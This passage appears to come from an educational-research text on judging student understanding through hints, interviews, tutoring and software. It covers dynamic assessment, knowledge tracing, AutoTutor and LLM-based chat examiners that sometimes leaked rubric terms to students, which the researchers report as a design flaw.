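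Maya's teacher could give her the problem about the leaves and ask her to say what she is thinking as she solves it. In *Tell Us What You Really Think* (2023), 201 people thought aloud while answering verbal puzzles that, like the one about the bat and ball, have a tempting wrong answer. Most of the correct answers involved reflection, but some did not, and no one could have told which from the answers alone.

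Other defenders question what Nisbett and Wilson's studies show. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. On this view, a shopper might know how she compared the stockings without knowing that their position influenced her choice.

The strongest new evidence for the defenders comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). In each of three studies, 300 people recruited online made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, which differed in nine features such as size or quality of plot. Participants then said how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these reports with weights inferred from the choices. For the average participant, the two correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 in the studies of homes and 0.57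 in the study of films. Observers who had seen all of a person's choices judged the weights less accurately than the person did, which suggests that participants were not just inferring their reasons from their own behaviour.

Participants were less accurate about the method they had used, such as whether they had weighed every feature or relied on a shortcut. Morris and colleagues also asked about preferences right after participants had made 100 similar choices. A student answering questions about an essay has to remember decisions she made once, perhaps weeks earlier, so her account of how she wrote it is probably less reliable than these results suggest.

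## What does an answer show when the question has helped the student?

Suppose Maya's teacher asks why a lack of variation would keep the moths pale, and Maya can't say. The teacher gives her a hint, "Think about which genes the surviving moths pass on." Maya then gives the explanation her teacher hoped for, that the survivors have the same genes for colour as the moths the birds ate, so their young will be just as pale. She may have known this already and needed only a reminder of what the question was about, or she may have worked it out from the hint, which contains most of the explanation.

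### Drawing out knowledge and supplying it

Teachers call this kind of temporary help scaffolding. Wood, Bruner and Ross introduced the term in a 1976 paper on how an adult helps a child with a task the child can't yet do alone. The adult takes control of the parts that are too hard so the child can concentrate on the rest. They argued that a child who had this help could then master the task much faster than by struggling alone.

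Educators usually explain scaffolding with a theory by the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, though he never used the word. He distinguished what a child can do alone from what the child can do with guidance from an adult or a more capable classmate, and called the gap the zone of proximal development. In *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, Hendrick describes how educators later combined scaffolding with Vygotsky's theory, treating it as the theory's classroom form.

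A tutor can give as much help as the child needs, because the aim is for the child to learn. A teacher assessing Maya has a harder choice. Without help, Maya may get no credit for something she knows, perhaps because she misread the question, but with help she may get credit for something her teacher has just told her.

An invented example shows how much a hint can weaken an answer as evidence of understanding. In a class of 100, half the students understand natural selection. When the teacher asks for an explanation without giving a hint, 80% of the students who understand give a good one, and so do 20% of the others. These percentages match the earlier ones for essays written without AI, so a good explanation again raises the teacher's belief that a student understands from 50% to 80%.

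Now suppose the teacher gives everyone the hint about genes along with the question. Of the students who understand, 90% (45 students) give a good explanation, and so do 60% of the others (30 students). A good explanation now raises her belief that a student understands to only 60% (45 out of 75). The likelihood ratio has fallen from 4 to 1.5.

The teacher can avoid most of this loss by asking first and giving the hint only to students who get stuck. If everyone who can explain without the hint could also explain with it, the same class divides like this:

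| What the student did | Students who understand | Students who do not | Probability of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained without help | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Explained only after the hint | 5 | 20 | 20% |
| Could not explain even after the hint | 5 | 20 | 20% |

The 60% was an average over 50 students who didn't need the hint and 25 who did. With these figures, the hint doesn't help the teacher judge which of the stuck students understand, because those who then succeed are no more likely to understand than those who still fail.

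The teacher could learn more from a less revealing prompt. Suppose that after "Can you say a bit more?", 6 of the 10 students who understand but got stuck give a good explanation, and only 4 of the 40 who don't understand do. A student who gives a good explanation after this prompt has a 60% chance of understanding, and one who doesn't has a 10% chance. So to interpret Maya's explanation, the teacher has to know exactly what she said to Maya beforehand.

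### Questions that teach

A prompt that supplies no content can still change what a student knows. Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994), in *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, tested this with 24 eighth-graders who had never taken a biology course. All read a 101-sentence passage about blood circulation from a high school textbook. Fourteen had to explain each sentence aloud as they read, and the other ten read the passage twice.

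Most of the researcher's prompts were of the kind that Pearce and Chiavaroli consider safe for examiners, such as "What do you mean?" At 22 points in the passage, the researcher also asked what a part of the system was for. The textbook stated the purpose of only half of the parts. It stated that the septum divides the heart lengthwise and that one side pumps blood to the lungs and the other to the rest of the body, but gave no reason for the division. One student reasoned that the septum must be like a wall that keeps the two sides' blood from mixing.

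Students took a test before reading and another at least a week after, when they could look back at the passage. The scores of those who had explained rose by 32 percentage points, compared with 22 for the others. On the hardest questions, which required working out things the passage didn't say, the students who had explained gained 22.6 points and the others 12.5. By the end, 8 of the 14 in the group that explained could describe the blood's whole route correctly, including its return from the lungs to the heart before it goes to the body. Of the 9 in the other group who had not known this at the start, only 2 could do so.

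One boy first believed that blood flows from the lungs straight to the rest of the body. When he read that it returns from the lungs to the heart, he explained the sentence to himself and corrected his mistake. Chi and colleagues think that explaining in small steps helps because students notice each conflict between the text and their own ideas while it is still easy to fix. About a quarter of the explanations in the study were wrong, but the errors didn't seem to hold students back.

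The experiment was small. The researchers had hoped that reading the passage twice would take about as long as explaining it, but those who explained it took an average of 2 hours and 5 minutes, and the others took 1 hour and 6 minutes. Part of the gain may therefore have come from the extra hour of study.

Follow-up questions take time and require students to explain, so for assessment it matters little which of the two helped them. Chi and colleagues hold that explaining, unlike thinking aloud, adds new inferences. If an examiner asks Maya to explain herself for twenty minutes, she may understand more at the end than she did at the start. She would have no textbook to learn from during an oral examination, but she could still connect ideas she already had, such as her essay's claim that birds made the moths darker and her test answer that birds would make no difference.

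Poehner (2008), in *Prevailing Models of Dynamic Assessment*, also describes a consistent finding that having to talk through their reasoning helps people who usually do badly on ordinary tests more than people who already do well. The gap between weaker and stronger students might be smaller in an oral examination than in a written test, partly because the oral examination helps the weaker students more.

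### How an interview changes its own result

Most interviewers do more than ask for explanations. Welzel and Roth (1998), in *Do Interviews Really Assess Students' Knowledge?*, reanalysed recorded interviews from a four-month unit on simple machines for sixth- and seventh-graders. They rated the questions and the answers on a ten-level scale of complexity. At the third level, a student does something to an object, such as moving a weight along a beam. At the fifth, the student links two properties, such as how heavy the weight is and how far it hangs from the pivot.

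The main example is a sixth-grader called Jon, who had left blank a written question about a jeep stuck in the woods. The interviewer set that question aside and brought out a balance beam. He hung metal nuts on one side and asked Jon where to hang others to make the beam balance. When Jon guessed wrong, the interviewer released the beam, pointed out which way it was pulling and asked what Jon would do now. Later the interviewer turned the beam around to show numbers marking the distances, and Jon started using them right away.

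The interviewer then put two nuts at mark 2 and asked where a single nut would balance them. Jon said 4, which is right because 2 × 2 = 1 × 4. A few questions later, he reached the fifth level for the first time, when answering a question that already linked the weights to their positions. He never worked out the general rule in that interview. But Jon, who had left a blank on the written test, placed a weight correctly after the interviewer gave him a working model, feedback on his guesses and a numbered scale.

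The interviewer also held Jon back at times. Jon wanted to move the nuts around and see what happened, while the interviewer kept asking how he knew how far to move them. Neither seemed to notice that their aims differed. Welzel and Roth thought these questions kept Jon from working at the level he had reached.

After the unit, a different interviewer gave Jon another lever problem. Jon multiplied a load of 50 by its distance of 6 to get 300, and concluded that a weight at distance 3 had to be 100. He credited a classmate with the method. He needed much less prompting than before and reached the higher levels faster.

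Welzel and Roth's evidence doesn't support their conclusion that what interviewers take for a student's stable knowledge may be an artefact of the interview. They had no interviews without hints for comparison, and they rated Jon's ideas partly by reconstructing what he must have been thinking. Jon also did better from the start of the second interview, so something clearly lasted from the first. Benny, likewise, kept his rule for adding decimals through eight weeks of Erlwanger's teaching. A student's ideas can shift during an interview and still be stable enough to be worth measuring, but the record has to include the interviewer's contribution.

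### Measuring how much help a student needs

Dynamic assessment is one way to deal with the problem. The assessor helps students during the assessment and uses their response to the help as evidence. Poehner divides the field into two schools. One lets the assessor respond freely to each student, and the other uses scripted help so that the assessor can compare students.

The German psychologist Jürgen Guthke and his colleagues developed a scripted test of aptitude for languages. Test-takers see shapes paired with words from an invented language and have to work out the words for a new pattern. From the earlier examples, they can infer that a triangle beside a square is "gadu ski la", where "gadu" is the triangle, "ski" the square and "la" the side-by-side arrangement. After a wrong answer, the examiner works through five fixed responses:

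1. Asks the test-taker to think again.
2. Asks which of the earlier rows matter most.
3. Points to two particular rows.
4. Points to the differences in those rows between the positions of the shapes and the words.
5. Gives the answer and explains it.

The score depends on the number of hints and the time taken. The examiner also records which kinds of error the test-taker made and which kinds of help worked.

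Maya's teacher could prepare a similar series of prompts about the moths. She might first ask Maya to say more, then ask what happens to the moths that the birds don't eat, then what those moths pass on to their young, and finally explain. If Maya succeeds after the first prompt, she probably knew the explanation. If she needs the first three, she probably didn't know it but may be close to understanding it.

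Some psychologists object to freer forms of help. Milton Budoff, who pioneered dynamic assessment outside the Soviet Union, argued that it is hard to separate what the tester contributes from what the student understands and can apply. He gave everyone the same training between two ordinary tests and classified students by how much they improved. Followers of Vygotsky reply that it makes no sense to separate the tester's contribution from the student's, because they see interaction with other people as the source of development.

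The disagreement is partly about what the answer is meant to measure. The teacher's hints contaminate the evidence of what Maya can do alone, but Maya's response to them is the evidence of what she is ready to learn. Campione and Brown (1985), in *Dynamic assessment*, gave students increasingly explicit hints after wrong answers. The resulting score correlated at 0.60 with how much students learned between a first and a final test, compared with 0.45 for an ordinary ability score. This result is a good reason to use hints when deciding whom to teach next, but it leaves open whether hints help measure what students already know.

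### Help requests and state test scores

When a student gets a problem wrong in ASSISTments, an online mathematics program, the program breaks it into smaller steps, usually three to five, and offers hints on request. *Addressing The Assessment Challenge In An Online System* (Feng, Heffernan and Koedinger, 2009) used the program's records to predict scores on state tests. The predictions were more accurate from a statistical model that used only measures of the help students had needed than from one that used only whether they got the original problems right.

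Students who get help spend longer on each problem, however, so the comparison favoured the help measures. Comparisons of interviews with written tests have the same problem, because they rarely give both formats equal time. Feng and Heffernan's *Can We Get Better Assessment From A Tutoring System* corrected for this by using 40 minutes of work per student from two school years. One version counted only time spent on the original problems and scored only whether students got them right. The other also counted time spent on steps and hints towards the 40 minutes, so it covered far fewer problems.

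| | 2004–05 | 2005–06 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 628 | 764 |
| Problems completed, original problems only | 22 | 31 |
| Problems completed, with steps and hints | 11 | 13 |
| Variation in state test scores explained, original problems only | 17% | 38% |
| Variation in state test scores explained, with steps and hints | 24% | 43% |

The version with help predicted scores somewhat better in both years, even though it covered only half as many problems in the first year and fewer than half as many in the second. When Feng and Heffernan tested the first year's models on students whose data they had not used to build them, the average error fell only from 9.01 to 8.70 points, a difference that could be due to chance. A cautious reading is that the help did not make the predictions less accurate and that students were also learning during the test.

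Hint requests explained only part of the gain in prediction. In the first year, a student who asked for one more hint per question than a similar classmate had a predicted state score about 2.6 points lower. In the second year, hint requests added nothing once the model included the other measures, but the number of attempts did. The share of smaller steps that students got right was a strong predictor in both years. Since those steps are additional questions, the gain may come more from asking about each part of a problem than from counting how much help students used.

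The study also had no separate group that took an ordinary test. Both versions came from the same students' records, so students in the "original problems only" version had still received tutoring between problems. Students also chose when to ask for hints, and a student who asked to save effort would look the same in the data as one who was lost.

Despite these results, dynamic assessment is not widely used. *Dynamic Testing of Instructional Needs (2025)* notes that people often blame the time and labour it requires, and tests a shorter version with 66 fourth- and fifth-graders. Software can reduce the labour by giving the hints and counting them, as ASSISTments does. A conversation is harder to automate because nobody can list in advance everything an interviewer might give away.

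### A chat examiner that discounts prompted answers

Challen and Zilles (2026), in *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, tried to solve this problem at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. They built an examiner that questions students by typed chat, using two LLM-based agents. The interviewer talks to the student, while the evaluator stays hidden. The evaluator has the rubric and the model answers, rates the student after every message and tells the interviewer what to do next, such as asking the student to elaborate or moving to a new topic. The interviewer never receives the rubric or the model answers, so it should not be able to reveal them.

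The conversations have three kinds of question. Some ask for an explanation, such as how the Turing test works. In that test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Others ask the student to defend a position on an issue, such as whether AI can be creative, and the grade depends on the student's reasoning and response to counterarguments. The rest ask how the course changed the student's thinking.

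For each point in the rubric, the rating depends partly on how much the interviewer had to prompt. One point for the Turing test is who takes part and how they communicate:

| Rating | What the student did |
|---|---|
| Met | Named the judge, the person and the machine, and said that they communicate by text, after general prompts at most |
| Partially met | Named only some of them, or did so only in answer to a specific question such as "Who participates in the test?" |
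| Not started | Described no set-up or a completely different one, or added nothing to what the interviewer had said |

The evaluator combines these ratings into one of four grades: Excellent, Satisfactory, Needs Improvement or Unsatisfactory.

Challen and Zilles first tested the system on students simulated by an LLM. An LLM told to play a student who knows nothing about the Turing test may still describe it correctly, because its training data covers the topic. So the researchers invented a scientific method, the Korvath Procedure, and told each simulated student only what that student was supposed to know about it. After revisions, the system gave the intended grade to all five simulated students who cooperated. It also gave the lowest grade to every simulated student who knew nothing and tried to cheat.

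Eleven students in a course on AI literacy then used it in spring 2026. They could repeat three assignments as often as they liked, and the grades didn't count. A typical conversation lasted 19 to 30 minutes, depending on the assignment, and cost about 27 cents. The students also took a supervised version at the end of the semester. A technical failure left one of the 41 attempts ungraded. Of the other 40, 20 were graded Excellent, 10 Satisfactory, 5 Needs Improvement and 5 Unsatisfactory.

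After the course, Challen and Zilles had a different company's model regrade all 40 attempts from the complete transcripts, using the same rules. It gave only 2 an Excellent and matched the original grade exactly 35% of the time. To check whether the change of model explained this, they repeated the regrading with the model that had run the course. The two regradings matched exactly 65% of the time and were within one grade of each other in 39 of 40 cases, but each matched the original grades only about a third of the time. So the difference came mostly from how the live system graded. It built up ratings message by message and gave too much credit for points that students made only after detailed follow-ups.

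To find the cause, they created another simulated student, which had complete information about the topic but gave only one fact per question and never volunteered anything. By their rules, it should have received Satisfactory at most. The live system gave it Excellent, with every point in the rubric met. The interviewer had not been given the model answers, but in response to the student's short answers, the evaluator had put terms from them into its instructions to the interviewer, which passed them on to the student. When the whole transcript was reread, the grade fell to Needs Improvement.

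Challen and Zilles had earlier changed the evaluator to keep asking questions until the student had met every criterion or stopped improving. At first, it ended conversations once a student had mostly met the criteria, so some capable students never got the follow-ups they needed to earn the top grade. The change gives capable students a fairer chance, but each extra question could also give away part of the answer.

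Human graders disagreed about prompted answers too. Challen and Zilles each graded the same ten transcripts without seeing the machine grades, and gave the same grade to six. On one transcript, one of them gave Excellent and the other gave Needs Improvement. About half of the disagreement came from how they combined the grades for different parts of the conversation, and the rest from how strictly they credited unprompted knowledge. One of them was more lenient than both rereadings, and the other, who had designed the rubric, was stricter. The sample included a large share of disputed cases and was too small to establish which grades were right.

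They now plan to use the live ratings only to steer the conversation, and to grade from the full transcript afterwards, as Sarne and colleagues' examiner at Bar-Ilan University did. If the live ratings and the transcript grade differed widely, the case would go to the instructor. Human examiners who settle on a mark during the conversation could make the same mistake as the live system, and a recording would let a second marker check how much the first had helped the student.

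### Should a student lose credit for needing a question?

The simulated student that never volunteered anything had all the information and still got a low grade. A real student might behave the same way because she is shy or thinks a short answer is polite. Under the Illinois rule, she would lose marks for saying too little, even if she could answer every specific question correctly.

A student can't know how much to say, because the interviewer must never reveal what the evaluator is looking for. None of the ten experts on evolution who answered Nehm's open questions mentioned population stability, presumably because nobody had asked about it. If an interviewer had asked them about it directly, they could have earned only partial credit for the idea under the Illinois rule, because only general prompts leave full credit available. The vaguest general prompts, such as "What else?", are among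 the prompts that Pearce and Chiavaroli discourage.

The rule would be fairer if the credit depended on how much of the answer the question gave away. "Who participates in the test?" is a specific question, but a student who has never understood the Turing test probably couldn't answer it. "Is there a judge who has to guess which one is the machine?" is also specific, but the student only needs to agree. A correct answer to the first question could be nearly as strong evidence of understanding as an unprompted explanation, while agreeing with the second is almost no evidence. The Illinois system would be more accurate if it rated each question by how often students who don't understand the topic could answer it correctly, though someone would have to collect that information.

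The examiner can also follow a hint with a new problem and no further help. For example, Maya's teacher can hint that Maya should think about which genes the moths pass on, then ask the question about moths that ate different leaves as caterpillars. If Maya answers correctly, she can use the idea now, even if she learned it a minute ago. Whether she should get credit for learning it during the examination depends on what her mark is meant to certify. To find out whether the understanding will last, her teacher would have to ask again some weeks later, as Erlwanger did with Benny.

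## How well do tutors and tutoring programs judge what a student knows?

A tutor has to judge what a student knows during the session, while a teacher who asks again some weeks later can compare two answers. Tutors are better placed to do this than most examiners because they spend an hour or so with one student and can follow up every answer. Researchers have recorded many tutoring sessions to find out how much tutors learn this way. Some of them also wrote programs that question students and use the answers to keep a running estimate of what each student knows.

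### Questions in ordinary tutoring

In *Question Asking During Tutoring*, Graesser and Person (1994) studied graduate students tutoring undergraduates in research methods and high school students tutoring seventh-graders in algebra. The tutored students asked about 240 times as many questions per hour as a typical student asks in a classroom. The number of questions a student asked was unrelated to achievement, but higher-achieving students asked deeper questions once they had some experience being tutored.

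In the same sessions, the tutors still asked four out of every five questions, or about 104 an hour, according to *Collaborative Dialogue Patterns in Naturalistic One-to-one Tutoring* (Graesser, Person and Magliano, 1995). Most exchanges followed five steps: the tutor asks a question, the student answers, the tutor reacts briefly, the two of them improve the answer together, and the tutor checks that the student has understood.

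The computer scientist Kurt VanLehn, in *What Do Human Tutors Do?*, gives the example of a tutor who asks what happens when a computer boots up. The student says that it starts up the windows. The tutor says "Good" and asks what that software is called. The student says "Windows", the tutor explains that she meant the type of software, and the student asks if she means an operating system. She says yes, adds that booting up starts the operating system, and asks where the computer gets it from. Later she asks whether the student understands booting up now, and the student says yes.

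A transcript of this conversation would show the student saying "operating system", but only as a guess at what the tutor wanted. Graesser and colleagues found that tutors supplied more of the final answer than students did, even though the tutors had asked the question.

### What a "yes" is worth

Tutors rely heavily on asking students whether they understand. Person, Graesser and colleagues (1994), in *Inferring What the Student Knows in One-to-One Tutoring*, found that "Do you understand?" and similar checks made up 35% of tutors' questions in the research methods sessions. Students said yes 57% of the time, said no 7% of the time, and gave no clear answer the rest of the time.

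Students who earned an A in the course said yes to 46% of these questions, and those who earned a C− or D said yes to 52%. If we treat the A students as the ones who understood, a yes has a likelihood ratio of 46 ÷ 52, or about 0.9, which makes it very weak evidence that a student did not understand. The B and C students said yes most often, about 62% of the time. These differences could be due to chance, because the top and bottom groups had only about four students each, but there was no sign that a yes meant understanding.

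Students with higher exam scores were more likely to say no when asked whether they understood (a correlation of 0.42). Students need to know something about a topic to notice what they are missing. They may also say yes out of politeness, because a no can sound like a complaint about the tutor's explanation.

The content of students' answers was a much better guide. The share of a student's answers that were wrong, vague or missing correlated at −0.52 with exam scores, so one-to-one questioning does bring out useful evidence. But the researchers rated the answers from transcripts, with time to reread them, while a tutor has to judge each answer and choose the next question within seconds.

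The tutors also gave students poor information about how they were doing. After a wrong answer, they responded positively 31% of the time and negatively 24% of the time. They often gave the correct answer without saying that the student's was wrong. If Maya's teacher did this, Maya might agree with a correct explanation without noticing that it contradicted her own.

### Missing ideas and wrong ideas

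*Can Tutors Diagnose Students' Understanding?* (Jeong, Siler and Chi, 1997) compared what tutors thought their students knew with what the students actually thought. Eleven undergraduates each tutored two eighth-graders on how blood circulates. Twice in each session, the student drew the path of the blood and explained it, while the tutor drew the path as the student seemed to understand it. Equipment failures left usable data from 15 pairs.

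The researchers checked the drawings and explanations for 38 correct facts. Students missed 46% of them, and tutors recognised 63% of these gaps. But tutors noticed only 7% of the wrong ideas that students expressed.

The tutors were no better at judging whether a student had the whole system right. The percentages that Jeong and colleagues report are consistent with a total of 30 drawings. The student had the correct picture in 17, and the tutor recognised this in 14 of them. The student had a wrong picture in the other 13, and the tutor credited the student with the correct one in 9 of them. A tutor's judgement that a student had the right picture therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2 (82% ÷ 69%).

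Each tutor could teach their first student however they liked, but with the second they could use only prompts that supplied no content. When teaching freely, the tutors credited every student with the correct picture, so those judgements gave no information about which students actually had it. They did somewhat better when they could only prompt, recognising 70% of the gaps instead of 54%, and 13% of the wrong ideas instead of none. Prompting may have helped because students talked more and tutors less, but the tutors also had one more session of practice by then.

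In a fuller analysis published in 2004, Chi, Siler and Jeong concluded that tutors judge students by comparing the students' understanding with their own. A tutor who knows the correct account can notice that a student hasn't mentioned the lungs. But to notice that the student thinks blood flows from the lungs straight to the rest of the body, the tutor has to work out the student's mistaken account from the student's remarks. Maya's teacher could similarly notice that Maya hadn't mentioned mutation but miss that Maya thinks the moths changed because they needed to.

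A German team led by Stephanie Herppich found the same bias with 22 biology students who each tutored a seventh-grader (Herppich, Wittwer and colleagues, 2010, *Do Tutors' Content Knowledge and Beliefs About Learning Influence Their Assessment*). The tutors thought 82% of the pupils had a correct picture of the circulation, but only 36% did. After the session, the pupils took a 25-question multiple-choice test. The tutors predicted which option their pupil had chosen for each question, and were right 43% of the time.

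The pupils answered 49% of the questions correctly, so a tutor who always predicted a correct answer would have been right 49% of the time without meeting the pupil. By this measure, the tutors did slightly worse, even with what they had learned in the session.

Pupils learned more when their tutors predicted their answers more accurately (a correlation of 0.59). But tutors who assume that everyone understands will be most accurate about the pupils who do, so the correlation might have appeared even if accurate judgement did nothing for learning. It therefore doesn't show that training tutors to judge better would help pupils learn.

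### Experience and training

Herppich, Wittwer and colleagues (2011), in *Does Teaching Experience Help?*, found that experienced teachers overestimated their pupils about as much as university students did. The study compared 21 biology teachers, who had taught for 13 years on average, with 25 university students as tutors, and scored each pupil's picture of the circulation from 0 to 11. At the end of the session, the pupils averaged 7.9, while the tutors' drawings of what they thought the pupils believed averaged 10.1.

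The teachers did have a better sense of when they were wrong. Teachers who were more confident in their judgements were usually more accurate, while the students' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. An examiner who knows which of her judgements are doubtful can ask more questions or get a second opinion. *Benefits for Processes Cause Decrements in Outcomes* (Herppich, Wittwer and colleagues, 2013) summarises the same group's later work, which found that experienced tutors were more accurate in some respects and drew more mistakes out of their pupils.

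A 2013 experiment tested whether novice tutors could learn to judge what their pupils know. The researchers randomly assigned 39 biology students to tutor with or without a 45-minute training in explaining less, asking more questions and building on what pupils said. The training changed how they tutored, and their pupils revealed an average of 71 gaps or errors per session, compared with 32 for pupils of untrained tutors. But the trained tutors were no better at predicting their pupils' answers on a 16-question test, with 8.1 correct predictions compared with 8.2 for untrained tutors.

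Across all the pairs, tutors who had drawn out more errors predicted pupils' answers less accurately. Herppich and colleagues suggest that using an unfamiliar style left the tutors little attention for judging. Alternatively, pupils with more misconceptions may both reveal more errors and give answers that are harder to predict. In either case, the tutors could not use the evidence that good questions brought out.

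It is unclear whether tutors would teach better if they could diagnose wrong ideas. VanLehn's review cites a study in which tutors became more effective after learning what their students were missing. In another study, telling tutors about students' misconceptions changed neither how they tutored nor how well it worked. They usually taught the correct material again, which was enough for most students. An assessor still needs to know about a misconception, because it is part of what the student believes.

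### Turning answers into an estimate

Software can keep track of every answer a student gives, which a busy tutor can't. Programs called intelligent tutoring systems tutor step by step and adapt to an estimate of what the student knows. The classic way to calculate this estimate is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in 1994. For each skill, the program stores the probability that the student has mastered it and updates it after every answer.

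The calculation allows for two kinds of misleading answer. A student who has the skill may still answer wrongly (a slip), and a student who lacks it may answer correctly (a guess). If p is the probability of mastery before the answer, the probability after a correct answer is

p × (1 − slip) ÷ [p × (1 − slip) + (1 − p) × guess]

Suppose p is 0.40, the slip rate is 0.10 and the guess rate is 0.20. A correct answer gives

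0.40 × 0.90 ÷ (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.20) = 0.36 ÷ 0.48 = 0.75

A teacher can reason the same way about essays and follow-up answers. A correct answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.20, or 4.5, which raises the odds from 2:3 to 3:1. A wrong answer would lower the probability to 0.08.

The program then adjusts for learning. If it assumes that a student who lacks the skill has a 10% chance of acquiring it with each question, the estimate rises from 0.75 to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.10, or 0.775. A second correct answer would raise it to about 0.945. Many programs move the student on at 0.95, so this student would get one more question.

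The allowance for learning suits teaching, but an examiner should be wary of it because it raises the estimate whether or not the student learned anything. The formula also does not account for hints, although a correct answer is weaker evidence when the student had one. Tutoring programs therefore commonly score only the first attempt and count a request for a hint as a wrong answer, but ASSISTments also used the amount of help as evidence.

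The program's designers also have to decide what counts as one skill. If they treat "placing the decimal point" as a single skill, Benny's correct multiplications will raise the estimate and his wrong additions will lower it. The estimate will end up somewhere in the middle, which doesn't describe him, because he applies one rule consistently. If they treat multiplying and adding as two skills, the program will show that he can do one and not the other, but not why.

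VanLehn points out that human tutors, like tutoring programs, keep track of which correct ideas a student has but not which wrong ones. Some programs do include a list of known errors that designers wrote in advance.

### AutoTutor

Knowledge tracing needs answers that a program can mark as right or wrong. AutoTutor, which Arthur Graesser and his colleagues developed at the University of Memphis, was an early attempt to assess explanations in conversation. It asks questions that take a few sentences to answer, such as why, how and what-if questions. *Scaffolding Deep Comprehension Strategies Through Point&Query, AutoTutor, and iSTART* (Graesser, McNamara and VanLehn, 2005) describes how AutoTutor coaches students towards an answer through dialogue.

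For each question, experts write a list of ideas that a good answer should contain and a list of common misconceptions. If AutoTutor asked Maya why identical pale moths would stay pale, one expected idea might be that the surviving moths have the same genes for colour as the moths the birds ate. A likely misconception is that moths turn dark because they need to. The program compares what Maya types with every item on both lists. When an expected idea is still missing, it goes through a cycle of moves that give away more and more of the answer:

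1. A pump asks for more without supplying anything, as in "What else can you say?"
2. A hint points towards the idea, as in "What do the surviving moths pass on to their young?"
3. A prompt asks for a missing word, as in "The survivors and the dead moths have the same colour...?"
4. An assertion states the idea for her.

The cycle resembles the fixed series of hints in Guthke's language test. Here too, the record of how much help the student needed with each idea is more useful for assessment than the final explanation, because every student who keeps going ends up with a complete one. ETS later used AutoTutor's engine to build conversations for assessment.

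The early versions of AutoTutor compared Maya's words with the lists using latent semantic analysis. This method uses a large collection of texts to find which words tend to appear in similar contexts, and represents each word as a vector with hundreds of dimensions. It combines the vectors of a sentence's words to represent the sentence, and uses the angle between two sentences' vectors to measure how close they are in meaning. If Maya's reply is close enough to an expected idea, AutoTutor counts the idea as covered.

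Maya doesn't have to use the experts' exact words, since the method treats "offspring" and "young" as close in meaning. But it ignores word order and handles negation badly. "The birds changed which genes were common" and "The genes changed which birds were common" contain the same words, so they get the same score. The comparison is good at detecting whether a student is talking about the right things, but poor at catching mistakes about how those things are related, and misconceptions often involve such mistakes.

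AutoTutor was also expensive to extend. Vanacore, Closser and colleagues (2026) note that most earlier tutoring systems worked like adaptive problem sets with feedback and hints, and that the cost of writing content limited the few that could hold a conversation.

### Learning more without better measurement

Developers built systems like AutoTutor mainly to teach, so they usually tested them by measuring how much students learned. In a 2007 paper, VanLehn and his colleagues reported seven experiments on whether conversation teaches more than reading. Some students discussed physics problems with a human tutor or one of two programs, including a version of AutoTutor, while others read texts that covered the same content. Students who had never taken college physics learned much more from conversation than from reading when the material was written for students who had. When the material suited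 the students' level, conversation was not reliably better.

VanLehn's 2011 review compared tutors by how closely they respond to a student's work. Answer-based software reacts only to the final answer. Step-based software gives feedback and hints on each step, which LearnLab's *Interaction plateau* compares to a form that checks every blank. Substep-based software, such as AutoTutor, also discusses the reasoning behind a step. In a talk, VanLehn (2008) described the effects people expected, which rose with each increase in interaction, up to 2 standard deviations for expert human tutors. The review found smaller effects that stopped rising. The software figures below come from VanLehn (2012), and the human one comes from the University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*.

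| Kind of tutoring | Average gain over no tutoring, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Answer-based software | 0.31 |
| Step-based software | 0.76 |
| Substep-based software | 0.40 |
| Human tutors | 0.79 |

The figures come from 165 comparisons for answer-based software, 28 for step-based and 26 for substep-based. The comparisons involved different students, subjects and tests, so the lower figure for substep-based software doesn't show that discussing students' reasoning does harm. VanLehn concluded that human, step-based and substep-based tutoring are about equally effective, and that all three are more effective than answer-based software.

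Large learning gains don't show that a tutor's questions measured understanding well. The human tutors in these studies produced large gains, but tutors like those in Memphis and Pittsburgh misjudged many of their students. Students have to think to answer a question, so they can learn from it even if the tutor learns nothing from the answer. For example, a teacher could ask everyone "Why?", ignore the replies, and still find that the class did better on the next test.

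In *Learning from human tutoring*, Chi, Siler and colleagues examined whether tutoring works because of what the tutor does, what the student does or the interaction between them. When they let tutors only prompt students, without explaining or giving feedback, students learned about as much as they did from ordinary tutoring.

A group's average gain also doesn't show which students understood the subject. To find out whether the questions measured understanding, a researcher would have to compare each student's answers in the conversation with that student's results on an independent test. An exam may also measure understanding accurately without teaching students anything.

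### Can an LLM name the misconception?

LLMs remove much of the work of writing content for AutoTutor, since they can discuss almost any topic and interpret replies that nobody anticipated. They could also look for misconceptions that human tutors miss. In *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue*, Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) tested how well LLMs identify misconceptions in 922 real conversations from Eedi, an online mathematics platform. Each conversation began with a multiple-choice question that a student had answered. Human tutors had recorded the student's misconception, and the LLMs had to pick the same one from a list of 546.

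When Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the conversation and the whole list of misconceptions, it was less likely to rank the right one first than a simple program that counted shared words. Breaking the job into three stages worked better. One LLM described the misconception in its own words, a program found the most similar descriptions on the list, and an LLM ranked these by likelihood. The best results came from Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on some of the conversations. They tested the system only on misconceptions that had not appeared in its training, a demanding test because most of the 546 occurred only once.

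The errors resemble those of latent semantic analysis, because the second stage also matches texts by similarity. One student thought that the gradient of a line is the point where it crosses the vertical axis, but the system diagnosed the student as taking the gradient to be the horizontal change. Both descriptions concern gradients, but a teacher would have to explain different things to correct them. Another student believed that a price returns to where it started after, for example, a 20% rise and then a 20% cut. The system diagnosed this student as calculating percentages from the new value instead of the original. Mitton and colleagues count this as a mathematical mismatch, but the two ideas are closely related, and a teacher might accept either.

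A tutoring conversation may also add no evidence about what a student was thinking. A student called David had answered that 7² is 14. The tutor explained that 7² means 7 times 7 and asked what that was. When David said 49, the tutor congratulated him and left without asking how he had got 14. The recorded misconception is that David confuses squaring with doubling, which anyone could infer from the 14 alone.

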